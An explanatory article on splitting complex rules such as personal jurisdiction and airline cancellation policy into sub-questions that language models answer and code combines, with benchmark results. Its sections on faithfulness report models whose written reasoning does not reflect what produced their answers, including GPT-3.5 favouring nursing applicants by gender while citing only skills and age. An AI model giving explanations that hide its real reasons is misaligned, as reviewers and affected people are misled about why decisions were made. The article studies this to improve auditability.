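# Splitting complex rules into simple questions for a language model and combining the answers by fixed logic

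## What it means to split a rule into questions

Many written rules, such as tax statutes, eligibility tests for benefits and company refund policies, join several requirements with "and", "or" and "unless". To check whether a case meets such a rule, one can give a language model the whole rule and the facts and ask for the answer at once, which is called direct prompting. One can instead break the rule into simple questions, have a model answer each one from the facts, and combine the answers with a fixed logical formula. This is called decomposition.

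A *rule* here is any written specification used to decide cases. Each requirement, alternative or exception in it is a *condition*. A *sub-question* tests one condition on one case and usually has a yes-or-no answer. The *combining formula* is the fixed logical expression or short program that turns the sub-answers into a *verdict*, the final answer on whether the case meets the rule. The sub-questions and the formula together are the rule's *decomposition*.

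A large language model is a program that builds a response by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Models of around 2022 did badly at school arithmetic when they had to answer immediately, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and the models then wrote out a series of intermediate reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%. Working in steps has since become routine, and the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes the "reasoning systems" released in 2025 as working this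 way. A chain of thought may well go through a rule condition by condition, but nothing outside the model fixes which conditions it checks or how it combines them.

### A rule with three conditions

Personal jurisdiction is a court's authority over a particular defendant. In the United States, the rule limits where a plaintiff can sue. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Introduction to Personal Jurisdiction* explains that this is partly a matter of fairness, since someone who lives in Oregon should not have to defend a lawsuit in Maine that has no connection to Maine. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models by Neel Guha and colleagues, includes a task based on a simplified version of the rule. Under that version, a court has jurisdiction over a defendant who lives in its state. It also has jurisdiction over a defendant who lives elsewhere if the defendant has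 sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises from those contacts.

The rule has three conditions:

- A: the defendant's domicile is in the state.
- B: the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state, for instance by marketing or shipping products there.
- C: the claim arises out of those contacts.

The combining formula is "A or (B and C)".

The words "and", "or" and "not" are *connectives*. They join or reverse statements, and the truth of the result depends only on the truth of the parts, so a small table can define them completely. P and Q stand for any two statements.

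| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q | not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no | yes |

"Or" here includes the case where both parts hold, which everyday English sometimes leaves out. "Unless" usually means "and not", so it doesn't need its own column. For example, if a shop refunds purchases within 30 days unless the customer has opened the box, the formula is "within 30 days and not opened". Brackets matter as much as the connectives. If the jurisdiction rule were written as "(A or B) and C", a court couldn't hear a case against a resident of its own state when the claim arose somewhere else.

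### One case, answer by answer

Dustin lives in Arizona and earns his living fixing computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On the way to a job in Washington, he has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, who is from Texas. He goes home to Arizona, and Laura sues him in Oregon. In *Chain of Logic*, Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 work through the case as follows.

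Is Dustin's domicile in Oregon? No, he lives in Arizona. Does he have sufficient contacts with Oregon? Yes, he repairs computers there. Does the claim arise out of his contacts with Oregon? Yes, the crash happened there. Replacing the letters in the formula with these answers gives "no or (yes and yes)". This simplifies to "no or yes", which is yes, so the Oregon court has personal jurisdiction over Dustin.

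Someone who doubts the verdict can check the answer to C, because once A is no and B is yes, the verdict is the same as that answer. C is open to argument. The yes to B is based on the repair jobs, but the yes to C is based on the crash, which happened on the way to a job in a different state. When GPT-3.5 wrote an ordinary chain of thought on the same facts, it treated the crash as unrelated to the repair business and concluded that there was no jurisdiction. Servantez and colleagues count that as an error. The task's own web page, Hazy Research's *personal_jurisdiction*, supports them, because for C it requires only that the conduct in dispute involve the state or its citizens in some capacity.

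Courts differ on this point. *Steps in analyzing specific and general jurisdiction*, a teaching page for law students, lists several tests they use. One test is whether the claim would have arisen without the contact, and another is whether the contact is itself evidence for the claim. The page illustrates both with a driver who crashes in another state, and it treats the driving as the contact. On that reading, Dustin's C is also a yes. The legal test is also wider than LegalBench's wording. The law firm Benesch, in a note on a Supreme Court case against Ford, says the claim must "arise out of or relate to" the defendant's contacts. The "or" would split C in two and turn the formula into "A or (B and (C1 or C2))". LegalBench's simplified rule leaves it out, so any decomposition of that rule does too.

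This argument doesn't concern A or B. Decomposition confined the hard legal question in Dustin's case to a single sub-question, but didn't settle it. The *trace* is the record of every sub-question, the text it concerned and its answer. A reviewer can check it line by line.

The same formula decides other cases. In LegalBench's own version of the story, Dustin likes to ski in Colorado, the crash is again in Oregon, and Laura sues him in Colorado. The expected verdict is no. Two further LegalBench cases depend on other parts of the formula. In one, a bicycle seller who advertises in Texas newspapers meets a customer in Louisiana and sells her a bike, which injures her just after she rides it into Texas. In the other, Tony, a Texan, gets into a fight in Michigan, and the other man sues him in Texas.

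| Case | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin, sued in Oregon | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dustin, sued in Colorado | no | either | no | no |
| Bicycle seller, sued in Texas | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tony, sued in Texas | yes | either | either | yes |

"Either" marks an answer that cannot change the verdict. For example, nobody has to decide whether ski trips are sufficient contacts with Colorado, because C is no. Three yes/no conditions allow eight combinations of answers, and the formula gives a yes for five of them. Hazy Research sorts the task's 50 cases into four kinds: domicile; no sufficient contacts; contacts but an unrelated claim; and contacts and a related claim. Together, these kinds cover all eight combinations.

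### Four jobs

Before anyone could ask whether Dustin lives in Oregon, someone had to find the three conditions in the rule and work out how they connect. Finding the conditions and writing the formula can be done once per rule, but answering the sub-questions and computing the verdict must be repeated for every new case. A person, a model or code can do any of these four jobs, and the systems researchers have built differ mainly in who or what does each job.

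In the earliest work of this kind, *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos, 2021), people did the first two jobs. Two of its authors read 193 government policies, wrote yes/no questions for each and joined the questions into a tree of "and", "or" and "not", which is a combining formula in another notation. Each tree took them 113 seconds on average. In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both jobs. They showed it 20 worked examples and had it write the questions, then prompted it again to join them into a Python expression. A model used this way is a decomposing model.

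Writing the formula is a separate task because a list of conditions does not always show how they connect. For example, UK guidance on Statutory Maternity Leave gives two bullet points: the applicant is an employee and not a "worker", and the applicant gives the employer the correct notice. There is no "and" between the bullets or phrase such as "all of the following" before them, so the reader has to know that both must hold. In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of 100 pairs of a question and a rule text from government sources. About 41% involved an "or" and 27% an "and", and in 13% of cases the text did not indicate which was meant.

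Answering the questions requires the facts of the case. The answering model can be much smaller than the model that wrote the questions. Both the 2021 system and that of Erwin and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa, a compact language model, trained to judge whether a scenario answers a question yes, no, or not at all. For some conditions, code can do most of the answering. Another LegalBench rule lets a federal court hear certain disputes only if more than $75,000 is at stake. If William sues Theodore for $9,000 over medical malpractice and $35,000 over negligence, a model only needs to extract the two amounts from the text. A program can then add them and determine that the total, $44,000, is too low.

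The remaining job is to compute the verdict from the answers. In Chain of Logic, the language model does this at the end of a single long response that covers all four jobs, but most of the systems that followed the 2021 design leave it to code. One argument for code is that it gives the same verdict for the same answers every time, and that a lawyer or an official can read the formula and approve it before the first case arrives. A weaker argument, for short formulas, is the "knowing-doing gap" that van Duijn and colleagues describe, in which a model writes down a correct procedure and then makes mistakes in carrying it out. The problem goes away when an ordinary interpreter runs the procedure, but their evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 studies of games and planning, which are far harder to keep track of than "no or (yes and yes)".

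### Where the idea came from

ShARC (Saeidi et al., 2018) is a dataset of questions about government rules. In its standard example, a person who works for an employer in Canada asks whether they must keep paying UK National Insurance. Under the rule, people whose employer is outside the European Economic Area (EEA) must keep paying, but only for their first 52 weeks abroad. The person has not said how long they have been away, so the right response is to ask whether they have been working abroad for 52 weeks or less. Written as a formula, the rule is "52 weeks or less and not (employer in the EEA)".

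To build the dataset, annotators acted as an assistant asking such follow-up questions, while a program answered yes or no at random. Other annotators then filled in the branches that the random answers had missed. This produced a tree of possible conversations for each of 948 snippets of rule text. The follow-up questions worked as sub-questions, but ShARC had no formula for combining the answers. A system had to learn from examples when to stop asking and what to conclude. The 2021 work took its policies from ShARC and added the missing formulas.

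Meanwhile, researchers who weren't studying rules specifically were teaching language models to split up problems. Three methods from 2022 are notable forerunners of splitting rules into questions.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. The original question always comes last. For example, suppose Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The model first works out that Anna has seven, then answers that they have twelve together.

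In self-ask, a method from Ofir Press and colleagues, the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before giving a final answer. *IterCOMP* (2026), a paper on question answering, still calls it a prominent approach. Press and colleagues had found that models could often state two facts separately but failed to combine them, which they called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples where a model gets both x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) right but x → g(f(x)) wrong. For example, if x is a book, f(x) could be its author and g(f(x)) the author's year of birth. The same paper also found the gap in newer models.

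The method in *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a program. One prompt has a language model write a sequence of sub-tasks, and each goes to a separate handler, which may be another prompt, a trained model or plain code. The last handler's output is the final answer. For example, to join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", one handler splits the name into words, another picks out the first letter of each, and a third puts the letters together.

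All three methods answer a chain of questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a system has to identify the author before it can find out when the author was born. The conditions of a rule mostly don't depend on each other. Whether Dustin lives in Oregon and whether he does business there are separate questions about the same facts, and a model can answer them in any order or all at once. (C is a partial exception, since it refers back to the contacts in B.) In a chain, the last answer is also the result, so there is no separate formula for combining the answers, and that step is mostly left to the model. Decomposed prompting allows code for this step but does not require it.

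With self-ask, the questions in such a chain can fail to test the rule's conditions. When Servantez and colleagues tried the method on Dustin's case, GPT-3.5 generated questions about whether Oregon had "specific jurisdiction", "general jurisdiction" or any other basis for jurisdiction. It answered no to all three and concluded that Oregon had no jurisdiction. These questions repeat the original one in legal vocabulary and test none of the rule's three conditions.

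Joining the parts can also go wrong even when the parts are right. Zhou and colleagues had a model string together the last letters of the words in a list. It rarely picked a wrong letter, and most of its errors came from dropping or doubling one while joining the letters. In another test, the model translated commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions, and with least-to-most prompting it got 99.7% of the longest ones right. In seven of the 13 it got wrong, it treated "after" as "and".

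## Reasoning in one response or in separate steps

Servantez and colleagues designed Chain of Logic to prevent this kind of error, in which a model answers the sub-questions correctly but gets the overall answer wrong. The model writes down the rule's formula before it answers any sub-question, but still does everything in a single response.

In *external decomposition*, the model answers only the sub-questions, in separate calls or in separate fields of one structured reply, and code computes the verdict from the answers. The question trees of Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos worked this way in 2021. Both designs can use the same questions and formula, but they differ in how much information the model has when it answers and in whether anything forces the verdict to agree with the answers.

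### Chain of Logic

The method follows IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a scheme that lawyers use for legal analysis. The prompt contains one worked example and then a new case. It supplies step 1, and the model writes the other five. The last column shows how far GPT-3.5's accuracy fell in an ablation, a test in which Servantez and colleagues removed one step at a time.

| Step | Content | Drop without it (points) |
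|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label the input as rule, facts and issue | 25.9 |
| 2 | Pick out the rule's conditions and give each a letter | 12.9 |
| 3 | Write the formula that joins the letters | 14.8 |
| 4 | Turn each condition into a question, give a reason and answer true or false | 49.3 |
| 5 | Put the answers into the formula in place of the letters | 5.5 |
| 6 | Work out the result | 3.7 |

The worked example always applies a different rule from the case that follows it. The prompt for Dustin's case, for instance, included an example about diversity jurisdiction, the rule with the $75,000 threshold. GPT-3.5 couldn't copy a formula from that example, so it had to identify the conditions and connectives itself.

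The main test, from 2024, used eight LegalBench tasks. One covered personal jurisdiction (50 cases), six covered diversity jurisdiction (300 cases each), and one covered J.Crew blockers, a type of clause in loan agreements (54 cases). The averages below weight the three rules equally.

| Model | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 70.1 | 87.0 |
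| GPT-4 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 74.2 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 60.8 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| Average | 75.4 | 69.4 | 79.3 |

On average, Chain of Logic scored 3.9 points higher than direct prompting, the best of the six other methods. Most of that lead comes from GPT-3.5, which gained 10.7 points. With GPT-4 and Mistral, a variant of direct prompting that names the IRAC steps did slightly better than the plain version, and Chain of Logic beat that variant by only 1.7 points with GPT-4 and 0.3 with Mistral. Chain of thought did worse than direct prompting with every model. This may be due more to the example than to the reasoning, because every method that showed the model an example of a different rule did worse, except Chain of Logic.

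GPT-3.5 improved most on diversity jurisdiction, from 73.9% to 88.6%. On one of the diversity jurisdiction tasks, where the model has to add up several claims before comparing the total with the threshold, Chain of Logic was 36 points ahead of direct prompting. The formula for that rule is a single "and", so writing it down can't explain much of the difference, which probably comes from writing out the sums. On personal jurisdiction, which has a more complicated formula, GPT-3.5 got 78% of the 50 cases right with Chain of Logic and 74% with chain of thought, a difference of two cases.

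The ablation figures are probably for the J.Crew task, although Servantez and colleagues describe the ablation as a test on personal jurisdiction. The personal jurisdiction task has 50 cases, so accuracy can only change in steps of two points and can't fall by 25.9 or 3.7. Five of the six drops exactly match a fall from 94.4% on a set of 54 cases, and GPT-3.5 scored 94.4% on the J.Crew task, which has 54 cases. If the figures are for that task, GPT-3.5 got two fewer cases right without step 6 and three fewer without step 5. Once the formula and the answers were in the text, it could usually find the verdict without writing out the substitution.

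Other methods showed more clearly how the last step can fail. In another version of Dustin's story, he lives in the state where Laura sues him, which is enough for jurisdiction. GPT-4, prompted with self-ask, asked about only two of the three conditions. It correctly answered that he lived there, but then concluded that the court had no jurisdiction. Its sub-answers were correct, but it treated an "or" as an "and". Chain of Logic makes this error less likely by having the model write "A or (B and C)" first. The error is still possible because the model generates the verdict as text.

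Newer models make similar mistakes when the rules are longer. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with many interdependent rules, includes a case in which a model correctly applied several rules about a plan's exposure but left out the one that turns their results into premiums and funding obligations. In another case, the model applied each rule correctly but failed to carry an intermediate conclusion forward. Both cases are much more complex than a formula with three letters, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would get "no or (yes and yes)" wrong.

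### Letting code compute the verdict

With external decomposition, Dustin's case takes three calls to the model. In the first, a program sends the facts with a question about whether the defendant's domicile is in Oregon. The program stores the answer and starts a new call with the same facts and the next question. No call includes the rule or the earlier answers, so the question for C has to name the contacts it refers to. After the third call, one line of Python, `verdict = a or (b and c)`, computes the verdict.

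Splitting a rule into separate questions changes two things at once. Code takes over the last step of combining the answers, and each question gets its own *context*, the text that the model can see while it answers. Most experiments have tested only one of these changes.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested the first in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*. In their system, a language model finds the relevant people, statements or criteria in a text, then marks each assertion in a list about them as true or false. A rule engine, a program that applies written if-then rules, derives the verdict. For comparison, they had the model do the same extraction and then give the verdict itself. On a task about who is eligible for clinical trials, the version with the engine scored 19.9 points higher.

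The large gap is surprising because this task involves hardly any logic. The engine concludes that a claim about eligibility follows from the trial's criteria if the model has marked it as following from them, so better handling of "and" and "or" can't explain the gap. More likely, the model reassessed the text when asked for the verdict and gave one that didn't match the answer it had just given. If so, code helps here mainly by keeping the verdict consistent with the model's sub-answers.

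Results on personal jurisdiction are more modest. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave all 50 LegalBench cases to two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each model got 92% right when it answered alone and 98%, or three more cases, when it only extracted the facts and an engine applied the rule. On the 25 cases that the team set aside for its main comparison, the engine and Sonnet 4.6 each got 24 right.

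There are reasons to discount even the three cases. The team works for Aethis, the company that makes the engine, and had seen the test cases while tuning the system. It also drew on standard treatments of federal civil procedure to write the engine's version of the rule, whereas the models that answered alone had only LegalBench's text and examples. The comparison does show that current models rarely fail on this rule in either design, so the 10-point gain over direct prompting that GPT-3.5 made on it in 2024 is no longer possible.

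### Separate contexts and faithfulness

The case for separate contexts comes from research on whether a model's stated reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful because the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, or because something the model doesn't mention, such as a hint in the prompt, influenced those steps.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question helps with either problem. They used an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, mostly about general knowledge and elementary science. One example is whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model answered under five conditions:

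- It gave an answer at once, with no examples.
- It gave an answer at once, after seeing worked examples.
- It wrote a chain of thought first.
- It wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single response, then gave its answer. For Scooby-Doo, these were what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.
- It wrote the same kind of sub-questions, but answered each in a new context that contained neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. It then received the list of questions and answers and chose a final answer. The study calls this *factored decomposition*.

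In the last condition, if a sub-question depended on an earlier answer, the model rewrote it with that answer filled in and then put it in a new context. The model produced the final answer in every condition. Factored decomposition therefore uses separate contexts, as external decomposition does, but no code.

Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning, so the experiment measured signs of it. In the truncation test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for the answer. If the model already gave its final answer after a small part of the reasoning, that answer probably didn't depend on the rest. In the corruption test, they inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. Two further tests introduced a bias, one by having the user name a wrong option as the likely answer, and the other by making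 A the right option in every worked example.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when examples were all A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

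Without any reasoning, the model got 72.8% right with no examples and 79.7% with examples. Factored decomposition beat both but scored 4.2 points lower than chain of thought. However, its answers depended more on the written steps, and a wrong suggestion misled the model less than half as often. The methods differ little in the last row, and the study attributes the small gain there to noise.

The middle column separates the effect of writing sub-questions from the effect of isolating them. Answering sub-questions in one context made the model far more responsive to inserted mistakes, almost as much as factored decomposition did. But it didn't protect against the user's suggestion, which lowered accuracy even more than with chain of thought. The protection in factored decomposition seems to come from isolation, since a model can't follow a suggestion it doesn't see.

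Factored decomposition still scored 9.2 points lower with the suggestion, which the model saw both when writing the sub-questions and when choosing the final answer. When the task is to apply a rule, external decomposition can keep the suggestion out of both steps, because someone writes the sub-questions before the case arrives and the program that computes the verdict reads only the answers.

Bias can still enter by a third route, through the facts of the case. The model can answer a question about kangaroo pouches without any context, but it needs the facts about Dustin to answer a question about him. If a benefit application includes a note saying that the caseworker considers the applicant dishonest, the model receives that note with every sub-question unless someone removes it. The 2023 result is good evidence that isolation protects against bias in the text around a case, but not that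 it protects against bias in the case file itself.

The loss of accuracy may also be smaller for rules because their sub-questions need the case's facts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that in factored decomposition the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them when it got no useful answer. Sub-questions that a person has checked in advance and that always come with the case's facts should avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't include any, and it covered only one model.

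The truncation and corruption tests have no real equivalent when code computes the verdict. The formula determines how much the verdict depends on each answer, and anyone can work this out on paper, as with the answers marked "either" in the table of jurisdiction cases.

### The same trade-off in newer models

Models that reason at length before they answer have changed both sides of this trade-off. On faithfulness, the closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 experiment is *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* by Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026). They rebuilt factored decomposition for three open models, two versions of Qwen3.5 and one of Gemma 4. Their questions describe two people who differ in one respect, such as age or disability, and ask something that the text doesn't settle. In one example, a woman who uses a wheelchair and a woman with blonde hair sit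 on a panel, and the question is which of them knew her material.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers changed one piece of information at a time and recorded how much the model's answers shifted. They then compared this with how often its explanations mentioned that piece. A closer match gives a score closer to 1. Factored decomposition raised the score from 0.78 to 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, from 0.73 to 0.78 for the larger one and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma. All three scores rose, but the margins of error overlap. On a second measure, how well the explanation helps another model predict the answers, both Qwen models improved slightly and Gemma got worse.

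These gains look much less impressive than those of 2023, but the tests are different, so we can't tell whether the benefit has shrunk. Still, the results make it risky to assume that isolating questions will greatly improve faithfulness in a current model. Luo and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on these questions, so we also can't tell from their results whether isolating questions still reduces accuracy.

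There is no general reason why a more accurate model must also be more faithful to its reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) gave large reasoning models a piece of reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether their answers followed from it. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, it found no detectable link between accuracy and faithfulness. A developer who wants to know whether a system is faithful therefore has to measure that separately from accuracy.

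Separate contexts may now improve accuracy. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models two unrelated problems in one message and compared the results with those for each problem alone. On olympiad mathematics, every model did worse with two problems, by 10 to 20 points. On difficult science questions, the losses ranged from almost nothing to 14 points. The models also wrote much shorter reasoning for each problem. In other prompts with irrelevant material, the reasoning they cut was mostly the double-checking that normally follows a first answer.

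The effect is probably smaller for rules. When the irrelevant material was a long passage of Shakespeare, the loss was mainly on medium and hard problems. Most sub-questions are much easier than an olympiad problem. The sub-questions of one rule are also about the same facts, so the model doesn't have to switch between unrelated tasks.

Grading with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, is closer to applying rules because each criterion works much like a sub-question. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion. In one round, each request contained one criterion. In the other, each request contained the whole rubric, and the model returned a separate judgment for each criterion, which is the "slots" version of external decomposition.

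Their main question was whether cheaper, specialised classifiers could replace these models, and the answer was the same in both rounds. Asking about one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's, although part of the DeepSeek difference may come from how a reseller routed the requests. Rao and Callison-Burch still treat separate requests as the standard method. They cite research on the halo effect, in which a rater who is impressed by one quality of a piece of work also rates its other qualities too highly. Similarly, a model applying a rule might find that an applicant clearly meets two conditions and then judge the third too generously. That risk is plausible, but these results don't suggest it is large. For an ordinary rule with simple questions, giving each answer its own slot in one reply seems a reasonable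 way to save money.

### What a trace explains

The other main argument for external decomposition is that it makes verdicts explainable. Simpson and colleagues contrast their engine with a language model, whose explanation may not match how it reached its answer. The engine returns the exact conditions it evaluated and the values it used, and a solicitor can compare these with the legislation. The argument has three premises:

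1. Code computes the verdict from the sub-answers and from nothing else.
2. The formula is fixed before the case arrives, and a person can read it.
3. The trace is complete.

If all three hold, anyone with the trace can recompute the verdict and see which answers it depends on. An official who refuses an application can name the condition that failed, and the applicant knows which answer to dispute. Sadowski and Chudziak add that because the code is consistent, different verdicts on the same case must come from different answers, so a reviewer knows to check those.

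Chain of Logic fails on the first premise because nothing guarantees that the model got its verdict from the formula it wrote. Its output looks like a trace, but the steps may be either an accurate record of the decision or a justification that the model produced alongside it. Servantez and colleagues recommend the method partly because a reader can retrace the steps and locate errors, which works when an error is visible in the text.

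Even with code, the argument only covers how the sub-answers lead to the verdict, not how the model arrived at the sub-answers. Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the experimenters swapped only the genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70%. It explained its choices in terms of skills, personality and age, and never gave gender as a reason.

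Suppose a hiring policy includes the sub-question "Does the applicant have the right personality for nursing?" The same bias could determine the answer. The trace would still contain a clear question, a quotation from the application and a "yes", and the code would combine that answer correctly with the others. Asking the model to justify each answer doesn't solve this, because the justification is just another, shorter chain of thought.

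Luo and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that hidden influences can affect each sub-answer and also which sub-questions or program the model writes, since it sees the whole input when it writes them. If a rule is split into questions before the first case, the objection still applies in full to the sub-answers, but not to the choice of questions. Whoever wrote the questions for personal jurisdiction didn't know about Dustin, so they can't have chosen them to suit him.

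How much separate steps help depends on the question. A hidden influence is unlikely to change the answer to whether Dustin lives in Oregon, because he lives in Arizona according to the facts. It could more easily change the answer to whether his contacts with Oregon are "sufficient". Separate steps therefore provide most of the claimed benefit for a rule made up of dates, amounts and addresses. They provide less for a rule that depends on words like "reasonable" or "suitable", because most of the decision is made within the sub-answers.

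The argument that the model's real reasons don't matter is convincing for a single case with a clear answer, but much weaker for borderline questions across many cases. Courts and agencies mostly review whether the facts support a decision, and a reviewer can check a sub-answer against the text without knowing what caused it. But if "sufficient contacts" could reasonably go either way, and the model leans towards yes for defendants with foreign names, every answer will survive review and the pattern will still be unfair.

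Finding such a pattern requires changing the name, asking the same sub-question again and comparing the answers over many cases. With external decomposition, this check can show which condition the bias affects, whereas with direct prompting it would only show that the verdicts differ.

Using separate steps also makes it possible to prevent some hidden influences. Luo and colleagues' method deletes from the input whatever the model's first explanation didn't mention, then asks again. For the larger Qwen model, this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6, while factored decomposition alone didn't reduce it. The two methods together gave the highest faithfulness scores for both Qwen models, 0.89 and 0.84, though again with overlapping margins of error. With a fixed rule, one wouldn't have to rely on the model's explanation to decide what to delete, because the person who writes the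 sub-question about domicile can specify that it needs the defendant's address but not his name.

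## What makes a good sub-question

The wording of a sub-question determines what the model has to do, such as look up a fact, interpret a term or do arithmetic. Models do some of these far more reliably than others, so a badly written sub-question can make the final answer wrong even when the formula that combines the answers is right.

Many of the examples here come from the simulated airline in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models as customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and uses software tools to look up and change bookings. Under the airline's policy, a customer can cancel a trip if they booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers their reason. They can't cancel once they have flown any part of the trip. *Think Before You Act*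 (2026) presents JevAct, a system that turns this policy into yes/no questions and code, then uses them to check what the agent is about to do.

JevAct's answering model, Kev, is a *decision model* and an open imitation of Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A decision model reads a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Because decision models can't write out intermediate steps, tests of them show which questions a model can answer without those steps.

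### One fact per question

*Atomic* is the usual word for a question that can't usefully be split further. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a paper on criteria for grading text, defines an atomic criterion as one with a single requirement that can fail independently.

JevAct's developers told the decomposing model to test one fact per question, but the model didn't always do this. One of its questions about cancellations asks whether the agent listed the details and whether the customer then confirmed them. If the customer agreed before seeing any details, only half of that is true. The fix is to split it into two questions: "Did the agent list the details of the cancellation?" and "Did the customer agree to those details?"

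When a sub-question contains an "and", the model combines the parts itself, outside the formula's control. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), models answering a compound question often go by whichever factor stands out most in the prompt. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a similar pattern in fact-checking, where a model tended to accept a claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them. A model applying a rule this way would approve cases that meet only part of a condition.

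*DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a second model to check that each proposed question is actually a question, asks about one thing, contains no conjunctions, and is verifiable and grounded. The ban on conjunctions is a crude test, because "Is this booking eligible for cancellation?" passes it even though it covers the airline's entire rule.

### Definitions and exceptions

The answering model may see only the question and the case, so the question has to include whatever the model needs from the rule. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) requires this for its system, which also compiles policies into questions and code. One of its policies covers when a support agent should pass a customer on to a human. "Did the agent escalate?" would be a bad question because the model would have to guess what counts as escalating. The paper's version asks whether the reply connects the customer with a human agent, and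 specifies that opening a ticket for a human specialist counts but giving out a phone number or a general support address doesn't.

Such definitions help most when the words are unclear. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) added a one-line description to each of Jev's options. Accuracy rose by 10.7 to 25 points when the option names were vague or invented, but hardly changed when they were clear. Politeness, capital letters and telling the model to play a role each made less than two points' difference. Bodner's tasks involved choosing a category rather than answering yes or no, but the same probably holds for sub-questions, so defining "escalate" should help more than defining "business class".

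An exception that limits the meaning of one term goes in the question that uses the term. For example, a question about a human agent should say that a phone number doesn't count as one. If an exception limits the whole rule, such as customers not being allowed to cancel after flying part of the trip, it needs its own question and a "not" in the formula.

JevAct avoids much of this problem by giving Kev the full policy along with the questions, but this makes the input long. For the airline, 41% of the inputs were longer than 8,192 tokens, and Kev's developer has validated the two smaller versions only up to that length. On a set of long inputs with 32 wrong actions, the 9-billion-parameter version caught two and the 27-billion-parameter version caught 11. With self-contained questions, JevAct could leave the policy out.

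### An answer in the text

A sub-question should be answerable from the case file as well as clear. If the only evidence is the customer's word, "Did the airline cancel the flight?" is a bad question. "Do the booking records show that the airline cancelled the flight?" is better, because the answer is simply no if the records don't show a cancellation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies this principle by counting each eligibility condition as established only if a tool result, such as a database lookup, confirms it. The principle doesn't extend to the customer's own choices and consent, which no database can supply.

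The writer has to get this right because the model usually won't point out that an answer is missing. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Jev an extra option to hand the question to a stronger model if it was unsure. Jev chose that option for 1.6% of 738 realistic decisions, and for only three of the 40 that it got wrong.

A sub-question should also use the original records where possible, rather than someone's summary of them. In another test by Yang and colleagues, Jev read a log of people joining and leaving projects, followed by a one-line summary of one person's projects that left out the latest change. Jev mostly repeated the summary, even though the log showed it was outdated.

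*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into parts clearly improved fact-checking when each part had its own matching evidence and was judged reliably. The benefit shrank, and sometimes turned into a loss, when the evidence was only for the claim as a whole or the judgments on the parts were unreliable.

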